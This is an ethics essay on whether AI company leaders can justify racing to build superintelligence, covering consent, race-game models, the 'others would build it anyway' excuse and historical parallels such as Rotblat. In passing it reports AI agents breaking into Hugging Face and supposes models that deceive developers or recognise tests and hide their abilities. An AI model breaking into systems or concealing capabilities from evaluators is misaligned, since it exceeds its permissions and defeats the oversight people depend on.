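Bostrom's figures cover only people who are already alive. He leaves future generations for later work, so his calculations omit what many people think is worst about extinction. His averages can also hide large losses. He notes that his probability can equally be read as the fraction of humanity that dies. His simple calculation would therefore favor a scheme certain to kill 96 people in every 100 and give the other four 1,400 years each, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. His later versions give the extra centuries less weight, which makes waiting more attractive.

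Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable have reason to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. An executive could therefore be sincere about both the danger and the benefits and still take a bigger gamble on everyone else's behalf than he should.

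### People who never agreed

Häggström asks his readers to imagine a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them all. The family refuses. Häggström grants that advanced AI might do far more good than saving five minutes, but he says it also puts eight billion lives at stake, and nobody has reliable odds. He adds that the driver asked the passengers first, while Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people whose lives he may be risking.

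Medicine requires the patient's informed consent in such cases, but Häggström accepts that this rule doesn't transfer easily. If everyone had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and if only some people had one, they would be deciding for the rest. He asks instead for democratic consent, given in elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he suggests the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

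Bostrom's premises suggest an answer to the objection that nobody consented. A halt would also be imposed on people who never agreed to it, including patients who might have lived if superintelligence had come sooner. This is a serious point, so the lack of consent cannot settle the matter alone. But it doesn't allow a company to choose for everybody. Even in Bostrom's own analogy, the decision about the surgery belongs to the patient, and a surgeon who operated without asking because the odds were good would be committing an assault.

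Small risks also add up. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström points out that if 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

### A risk that depends on the builders

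Amodei would reject the comparison with a gamble, since he denies that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. In his November essay he gives examples of how builders change the risk. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards the developer has built and tested. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether the company is willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against badly made or misused AI.

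He is surely right that the risk isn't fixed, since safety work would be pointless if it were. But the risk depends on all the builders, and a careful company does not control a careless one. Even a careful builder is still gambling with whatever risk remains.

Much therefore depends on Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz says that Amodei "has to take this position", since nothing else would justify his strategy, and that he asserts it without arguing for it. The missing argument is the more serious complaint, since the claim could be true even though Amodei needs it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he and his colleagues think it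 would probably also take an international agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one, and resume only if China were determined to race regardless.

Amodei opposes a pause but adds that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is important because it makes his building AI depend on a belief that evidence could change. But he didn't specify what evidence would change it.

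A catastrophe would come too late to be useful as evidence that safe AI is impossible. Bad behaviour alone does not seem to be enough, since he asked for slower progress, not a halt, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A recurring failure would be better evidence, for example if developers caught a model deceiving them, retrained it, and found the same deception in each of its successors. Even then, an optimist could say that the next method might work. "Impossible" is also a very strict condition. Someone could think that safe AI is possible in principle but not within two years at the present speed. That would be reason enough to stop, but the promise as he worded it would not apply.

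Good test results would not settle the matter either. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use, and that a clever model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. If safe AI is impossible, the evidence for that might therefore not appear until systems are very powerful.

One of Bostrom's models suggests a better promise, which replaces a launch date with a rule that developers launch after good test results and hold back after bad ones. The tests he imagines can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but not a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even such crude tests are worth having if the people in charge will let the results change their decision. Amodei has not published such a rule for stopping, but he has let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, so they may at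 least see the evidence he would be judging.

### Believing it and building anyway

In *Full speed ahead!* Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will strengthen Amodei's urge to press on. He thinks glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, and that great intelligence doesn't protect people from reasoning their way to the conclusions they want. If Häggström is right, Amodei could be sincere at every step and still be fooling himself.

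When people act against what they say they believe, others usually take it as proof that they don't mean it. *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (2025), a psychology paper, notes that journalists and lay observers often assume that beliefs are the main drivers of behaviour, and argues that earlier theories never explained when a particular belief does affect what people do. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also questions the assumption in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). He describes a man called Kaipeng, whom the Stoics have completely convinced that death is not bad, yet who trembles on the battlefield and takes care to avoid dying. Another of his characters, Ben, reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed, but drives straight towards it the next morning and again the day after.

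For Schwitzgebel, believing something means having many tendencies. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so and agree when others say so, but he will also skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters. When a person has only some of these tendencies, Schwitzgebel thinks it is wrong to say flatly either that he believes the thing or that he doesn't. Other philosophers disagree. Some hold that belief goes with considered judgement, so Kaipeng does believe that death is not bad, and others that it goes with conduct, so he doesn't. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, suggests that a person's confidence can change with the setting. On that view, an executive might fear extinction when an interviewer asks about it and hardly at all in a meeting about next quarter's product.

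An AI executive who warns the public, pays for safety research and trains the next model as fast as he can appears to act against his own warning. If Schwitzgebel is right, he may be neither lying nor fully convinced. But he is only partly like Ben and Kaipeng, because taking the wrong road and trembling are lapses that a person hardly chooses. Founding a company, raising billions of dollars and planning years ahead are deliberate acts that leave plenty of time to notice the conflict. Weakness of will can hardly explain all of that. Self-deception fits better, since it can last for years and survive extensive planning.

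Schwitzgebel also allows for what he calls excusing conditions. A skater who thinks the ice is thin may fail to warn others because the sun is in his eyes, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in. In either case, his silence isn't evidence about what he believes. An executive's confidence in his own safety work, his hope of curing disease and his fear of his rivals could all serve as excuses. But Schwitzgebel insists that excuses must have limits, because otherwise one could attribute any belief to anybody, whatever they did. An executive who says he builds only because his rivals do should welcome a verifiable agreement with them to stop. If he turned one down, that excuse would no longer apply.

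## Would someone else build it anyway?

An executive who says he builds AI only because his rivals do is making a counterfactual claim about what they would have done if his company had not taken part, and outsiders can check much of it. Scher and colleagues report that Musk explains his part in the race by his belief that superintelligence would come without him. Amodei makes the claim about countries as well as companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. In his November essay he called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

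The claim that someone else would build AI anyway predates most of the companies that make it. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later, after Musk sued the company.

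The reply predicts that someone else would build the technology, that they would do so about as soon, and that they would be less careful. A company needs all three predictions to show that its absence would make the world more dangerous. If its rivals would take ten years longer, researchers would have ten more years to make the technology safe. If its rivals would be just as quick and careful, its absence would make no difference.

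### Who would build it, and how soon

If a single American company stopped building AI, that would hardly delay the technology. The companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and many of the departing company's researchers would presumably go to work for the others.

If every American company stopped, the delay would be longer but still short. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. They thought the next closest country would catch up with the frontier in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere. They argue from these figures that a halt has to be global.

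In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which caught up with what American companies were selling in one skill. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. It also cost roughly 40% less. Sacks noted that no Chinese model had topped that ranking before.

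But the American companies were not selling their best models. That summer OpenAI credited an unreleased version of Astra with advances on ten major open problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Chinese companies may also owe some of their speed to American models. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, that is, to train their own models on the outputs of better ones. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the agencies are right, a lag of a few months shows how fast Chinese companies can follow American ones, but they would progress more slowly without better models to learn from.

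China also has fewer chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. In a policy paper about the year 2028, Anthropic argues that the democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on the same bottleneck. Inspectors would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor any group of more than 16 top-end chips. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

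Skilled people are also concentrated in a few companies. When "Pacing the Frontier", a petition by AI company staff, appeared in July 2026, LinkedIn listed about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, many of whom are not researchers.

So Amodei's case for chip controls is hard to reconcile with his claim that stopping is infeasible. If governments can hold China back by withholding chips, China would not keep going at the same speed after an American halt. The US government can also stop its own companies, at least from selling. In the summer of 2026 it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Stopping research is harder than stopping a release, but a halt seems to be infeasible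 mostly because governments don't want one. That is a serious obstacle, but speeches by AI executives can affect it, unlike the supply of chips.

### Would the others be less careful?

This prediction has the least evidence behind it, and the founders who distrusted one another's companies can't all have been right. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei warned against dismissing the break-in as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That was candid, but it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic is a different sort of company from its rivals.

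When the rival is China, people often conflate two fears. One is that a Chinese company would lose control of its system. The builder's politics make little difference to that danger, since a superintelligence that nobody controls is just as deadly if it is built in California. The other fear is that the Chinese government would keep control and use the system to dominate other people. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses this second fear. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points out that Amodei himself names the Chinese people as the most likely victims of their government's AI, and objects that being authoritarian does not make a government a threat to other countries. That is logically true, but any government, including a democracy, might become a threat to others if it gained a decisive military advantage.

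The best evidence that a Chinese rival would be less careful is Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. Once the weights are public, anyone can modify the model, and Moonshot can't recall it. But American companies support open weights too. In the same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter backing the practice. Chinese officials also talk about the dangers of AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security, for example, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

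### Two kinds of race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as the classic prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. That description also fits the assurance game, in which each player would prefer to hold back if it were sure the others would too. The table ranks the outcomes for company A, which has one rival, B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

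| A | B | A's ranking in a prisoner's dilemma | A's ranking in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in whether A would rather win alone or hold back together with B. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for A whatever B does, so a promise to hold back is worthless unless someone can enforce it. In the assurance game, A should race only if it expects B to. If we treat the rankings as amounts and A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 1 + 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2 + *p*. A should therefore hold back whenever *p* is more than one half. If A had three rivals and all of them had to hold back, it would have to be about 80% sure of each.

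*Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. The teams also feel a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

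Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's skill. The weaker team trails by a gap, *d*, and can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the weaker team, where *e* is the enmity between them. The weaker team will therefore cut corners to overtake if *s* is above *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets *s* at *d*/*e*. If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe.

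Amodei has made much the same argument for staying ahead of China. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter, he said that if America is not ahead, "there's this racing dynamic". The model supports him, but it applies equally to the American companies, whose leads over one another are short. It also counts against new entrants, because the leader's advantage tends to shrink as teams are added. If skill varies at random between a minimum and a maximum, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of that range when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. In the model, extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. The researchers were surprised to find that information can too, because teams that know how close their rivals are cut more corners.

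The teams in the model cannot agree to slow down, but Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman think governments could. Their paper *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against an American crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. The case for such a programme assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if it would, a rival that saw it was losing would have a strong motive to attack or sabotage the leader before it finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power might also be too powerful for its makers to control, and a government that did control it could overpower its own citizens as easily as foreign ones. The assumption used to justify the race therefore also implies that winning it could be disastrous. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face what they call a trust dilemma (an assurance game), and that cooperation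 is both preferable and achievable.

I think their argument is strong against someone who accepts the warnings, and weak against someone who doesn't. 

An executive who expects the winner to lose control of the system has no reason to prefer winning alone to a joint halt. He should therefore see the race as an assurance game, in which he would stop if he trusted the others to stop. A leader who thinks the danger is small and the prize is enormous will see a prisoner's dilemma, in which he does better by racing whatever the others do. President Trump's remark in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" fits the second view.

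### A claim that can make itself true

In an assurance game, the belief that others will race is enough to start a race that nobody wants. A bank run works the same way, since even a sound bank can fail if each depositor expects the others to withdraw their money. Every executive who says stopping is infeasible gives rivals another reason to think he won't stop.

OpenAI's history suggests that building AI because someone else would can lead others to build it sooner. Its founders expected Google to build powerful AI anyway and started OpenAI as a counterweight. Google's researchers did invent the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, but the company was slow to release a chatbot to the public. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and opened their own chatbot, Bard, to the public within four months. By then several people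 who had left OpenAI had founded Anthropic, and Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023. Altman may have been right in 2015 that Google would build powerful AI, but he was probably wrong if he thought it would do so as soon without OpenAI, because OpenAI made Google hurry.

Nobody knows how long Google would otherwise have waited. The transformer was public, chips were improving, and another start-up might have released a popular chatbot a year or two later. But even that delay would matter by Amodei's own reasoning. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

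### Do the companies act as if they want to stop racing?

A company that wanted a way out of an assurance game would try to give its rivals more reason to trust it. It could accept inspection, publish information it would rather keep secret, or support rules that bind it along with everyone else. Since July 2026, the companies have done some of all three.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published 'Pacing the Frontier', which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It asks the US government to support work with other countries on technical and political means of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. By that evening 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.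 Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and he wanted governments, not any one company, to make the decision to slow down.

The petition did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. Nate Soares, who works at the same institute as Scher, thought the wording far too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this way about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Yet one would also expect people in an assurance game to make such a modest request, since they need a way to check on each other before they can safely hold back. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that since nobody is willing to stop alone, "to survive we must coordinate to slow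 down".

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, he committed Anthropic to only one of his three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and then between governments. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Musk had all publicly agreed with him by that night.

Sacks answered the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead. He told them that they were the frontier, and that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was to agree not to build it. He said they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. Constantin (2026) reports the exchange in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

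Sacks is right that no law requires a company to train its next model. OpenAI showed this when, according to Altman, the Hugging Face break-in forced it to pause its own training. But Sacks's advice that companies "agree not to build it" has two weaknesses. American antitrust law is harshest when competitors agree to limit what they produce, so such an agreement might need the government's approval, which Sacks could have helped them get as chair of the president's council of science advisers. He had also warned in July, after Kimi K3 came out, that America would lose the race if it regulated itself too heavily. If slowing down because of a rule would hand the lead to China, so would slowing down voluntarily.

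In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws said coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They asked the AI companies to set up a mutually agreed framework immediately.

China's reaction shows how hard the international step will be. Amodei had asked for Chinese cooperation and, in the same essay, for continued limits on the chips that China can buy. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if America also restricted China's access to computing power. In an assurance game,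 this is a real drawback of the chip controls. They extend America's lead, which gives its companies more room for caution, but they also signal to Beijing that America means to win. The two governments still set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits might eventually help the companies trust each other's promises to slow down, but the accord contains no such promises.

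The companies then turned to what a limit might measure. In November Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and proposed perplexity as a common yardstick. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on this in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only when the safeguards are ready.

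Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thought perplexity a poor basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Companies could easily game it, and a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning. These are reasonable objections, though any measure will have flaws, and companies that want to keep racing can argue about measures for a long time.

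Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety standards outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, this openness makes a race more dangerous, because rivals cut more corners when they can see how close they are. But companies trying to agree on a limit need the same figures to check that everyone is keeping to it.

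## If others would build it anyway, does that justify taking part?

If a company's rivals would build the same technology just as soon without it, its chief executive could defend taking part in two ways. He could argue that the outcome would be the same without him, so nobody is worse off because of what he does. Or he could argue that the world is safer with his company in the race than it would be without it.

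The excuses "I make no difference" and "I make things better" require opposite evidence. To support the first, an executive has to show that his company is replaceable, meaning that its money, staff and ideas would have produced much the same systems elsewhere. The second can be true only if the company is not replaceable. An executive who relies on the first excuse therefore can't also take credit for raising the industry's safety standards, or for the diseases his models may help to cure, because by his own account his rivals would have done all that without him.

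Altman's 2015 email to Musk moved from one excuse, that AI was inevitable, to another, that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Even if AI was inevitable, that was no evidence that OpenAI, which did not yet exist, would build it better than Google.

### Can a wrong act make no difference?

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover tested the first excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". The essay begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that someone will also always be willing to work as a hired killer, a gas-chamber overseer or a police torturer. Few of us would accept the excuse from any of them. Yet he finds it hard to refute, especially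 for people who, like him, judge acts by their consequences. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the essay, he concludes that an act that genuinely makes no difference isn't wrong.

But Glover thinks that such acts are rarer than they seem. A scientist who turns the job down can do useful research that the other applicants might not have chosen to do. If he refuses on principle, he also makes weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, which an applicant who is merely rejected does not. He can also campaign against the research. If he took the job and campaigned anyway, people would think him a hypocrite and the campaign would suffer. Amodei ran into this problem when Sacks called his appeal for pacing an alibi.

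Glover concedes that these side effects might not settle the matter for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers, but says a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. The heads of the AI companies are much more like Russell. If one of them shut his company down and explained why, it would be front-page news around the world, and he could still easily support his family.

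Even a tiny effect on the risk of extinction matters because so many lives are at stake. Parfit says in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it may be irrational to consider a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not for a nuclear engineer to consider the same chance of killing a million. With about eight billion people alive today, a company that raised or lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would cause or prevent 8,000 deaths on average. The claim "I make no difference" would therefore have to be true to a precision that nobody could measure.

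The same reasoning applies to individual employees. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but who together cause agony. He thinks each of them acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim alone. A researcher whose work adds a little to everyone's risk could be in a similar position.

### When the excuse is literally true

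Parfit also considers cases in which one person's act changes nothing. In one example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each man can say that Parfit would have died anyway. In 1984 Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. By that standard, if several companies together caused a catastrophe, none of them could excuse itself by saying that the others would have caused it anyway.

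He later withdrew this answer. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) says that the gunmen together act wrongly, although neither does so individually if judged only by what his act actually caused. He thought he could explain what is wrong with each man's conduct without appealing to the group. If neither knew about the other, each was attempting murder. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because his promise made the other more likely to fire.

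Parfit's change of mind doesn't justify an AI executive's taking part, because he kept another argument. Suppose that two companies are heading for a disaster that either of them would cause alone. If only one stops, the disaster still happens and stopping has done no harm, but if both stop, they prevent it. Stopping is therefore never worse than carrying on and might be better, so each should stop if there is any chance that the other will.

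An executive who says he makes no difference is admitting that he could stop without making anyone less safe. Parfit grants that the case changes if refusing would itself cause losses, and a company's staff and investors would lose a great deal if it stopped. But those losses are small compared with even a slight chance of preventing extinction.

This argument doesn't work against executives who say they make the outcome better by taking part. If the remaining company is the more reckless one, the world may be worse off when the careful one leaves. It would still be best for both to stop, but the careful one stopping alone could be the worst outcome.

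### The keener rival

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, invented a case that fits this second excuse. George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. Williams says in *Against Utilitarianism* that a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they do, will think it obvious that George should accept. Williams doubts that this is the right answer, because it ignores a person's special responsibility for his own acts, as opposed to those of others.

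If Williams is right, an executive who lowers the total risk is still responsible for the risk his own models create. He couldn't simply offset it against the harm a rival might have done.

Glover thinks this way of thinking can become self-indulgent. He discusses Williams's other example, in which a visitor called Jim can save nineteen prisoners from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth himself. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to do it, Glover would admire his character but think his decision wrong. If Jim said he had read Williams and wanted to keep his integrity, Glover would think he cared too much about his own virtue, while others would suffer for it.

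I think Glover is right about Jim, but an AI executive's choice is much less clear. Jim knows exactly how many people he will save, and the prisoners are begging him to accept. An executive has to guess whether he is saving anybody, and he hasn't asked the people whose lives are at risk.

George's case also differs from an AI company's in two ways. He would do some good by working with less zeal than his rival, but a careful AI company usually says that it must stay near the front of the race to have any influence, so it has to do the work about as well as its rivals. And George would be joining an existing laboratory, whereas Altman, Amodei and Musk helped to found theirs.

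### Arms dealers and drug sellers

Governments have long used the same excuse for selling weapons. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls it the inconsequence argument, which holds that a sale to an oppressive regime can be permissible because the regime's victims end up no worse off than they would have been without it. He thinks the argument often fails. A heroin dealer could say much the same, since his customers would otherwise buy from someone else.

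A drug dealer can also argue that he makes things better by taking part. If he checks his heroin for deadly contaminants and a rival dealer doesn't, he may well save lives. That is a reason to prefer him to his rival, but it hardly entitles him to recruit new customers or build the largest heroin business in the city.

Unlike heroin, AI does a great deal of good, such as helping people write software, learn and do science. But defending AI development by its benefits is a different argument from saying that others would build it anyway. *The Sniper and the Psychopath* defends the weapons industry by arguing that it sometimes plays a morally valuable role, which, if true, would be a reason to make weapons even if nobody else did. Likewise, if AI's benefits justify the risk, they do so whether or not a rival would build it.

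Some other differences count against the AI companies. A company that releases a better model shows its rivals what is possible, whereas a heroin dealer doesn't help the dealer across the road invent a stronger drug. An AI catastrophe would also harm people who had never used a chatbot.

The defenders' best answer is that a careful company at the frontier can do useful things that nobody else is in a position to do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent years writing about catastrophic risks from AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a version of this argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, when he took a job at Anthropic in November 2025. He argues that such a company can show the industry good ways to test for danger, produce credible evidence of danger and support regulation. He judges that this outweighs Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, and says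 he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without the company.

A heroin dealer can't make that kind of argument. But Carlsmith calls this a first-pass view and says he is less sure than he would like that Anthropic does more good than harm. Such an estimate has to be checked against what the careful companies have changed. Carlsmith also says working there could be right even if the company did net harm, as long as his own work helped. This is close to the utilitarian case for George taking the job, and a safety researcher could make it at any company, including one that shouldn't exist.

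### The scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the atomic bomb in England and then, from January 1944, at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in New Mexico. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science and History, recorded in 1989), he says he took part only because he feared a German bomb. When he saw how much labour and money the Americans needed, he came to doubt that Germany could build one during the war, but he stayed because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The museum calls him the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for moral reasons.

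Many of his colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, and Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* why they stayed. Most often, they were curious to see whether their calculations were right, and thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat says these were the scientists with a social conscience, and most of the others were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

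Once Germany was out of the race, "Germany will get there first" no longer justified building the bomb. Saving lives in the war with Japan may have been a good reason to continue, but it was a new and separate reason, which people adopted when they were already building the bomb.

Rotblat's example doesn't show that the executives should leave now, because no AI company's rivals have dropped out as Germany did. He stayed for as long as he thought a German bomb possible. But he knew which rival he was worried about, and he noticed when it was gone. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and today the executives talk more about China. This change needn't be bad faith, since new rivals do appear. Still, an executive who gives his rivals as his reason should be able to say which of them would have to stop for him to stop too.

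Rotblat's departure had little of the influence Glover hopes a principled refusal will have, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he not discuss his reasons. He told people he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Jacob Coxon, who left OpenAI for Anthropic and then quit the industry in September 2026, was free to speak. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes his accusation that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

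### What the excuse commits an executive to

Someone who says he builds AI only because others would implies that he would rather nobody built it, or at least not yet, and he ought to act on that preference. Parfit argues that a person who makes the best choice available to him, given what everyone else is doing, may still fail to do what he should if he belongs to a group that could do better together and he could have persuaded it to. For an AI executive, this means publicly backing binding limits on every company, including his own. If he lobbied against such limits, he would be helping to preserve the race he gives as his excuse.

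An executive who argues that others would build AI anyway should promise to stop if his rivals stop. If they never do, he will never have to act on the promise. For it to mean anything, he would have to name the rivals, define stopping and say how he would check. The leading companies have not gone that far. In September they endorsed a slower pace, which is a different commitment. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would build AI first would no longer apply if those states stopped too. If he would still want to continue, he is relying on the benefits of AI to justify building it.

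Finally, the executive must not speed up the race. The excuse covers, at most, building what others would have built, when they would have built it. A company that releases a capability a year before anyone else could have can't blame its rivals for that year. It might reply that it needs the lead to be careful, as the model by Armstrong and his colleagues suggests, but then it has to use that lead to take more care.

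### Stopping whatever the others do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Scher and Soares work, wrote a book with Soares whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is their reply. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the book as arguing that OpenAI and other major companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that if they succeed, life on Earth will end.

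If no builder is careful enough to make the outcome survivable, "I make it better" is false. An executive could still say that he makes no difference, but then, by Parfit's argument, he should stop in case the others stop too. He could not defend continuing by saying that a rival would otherwise kill everyone a few months later.

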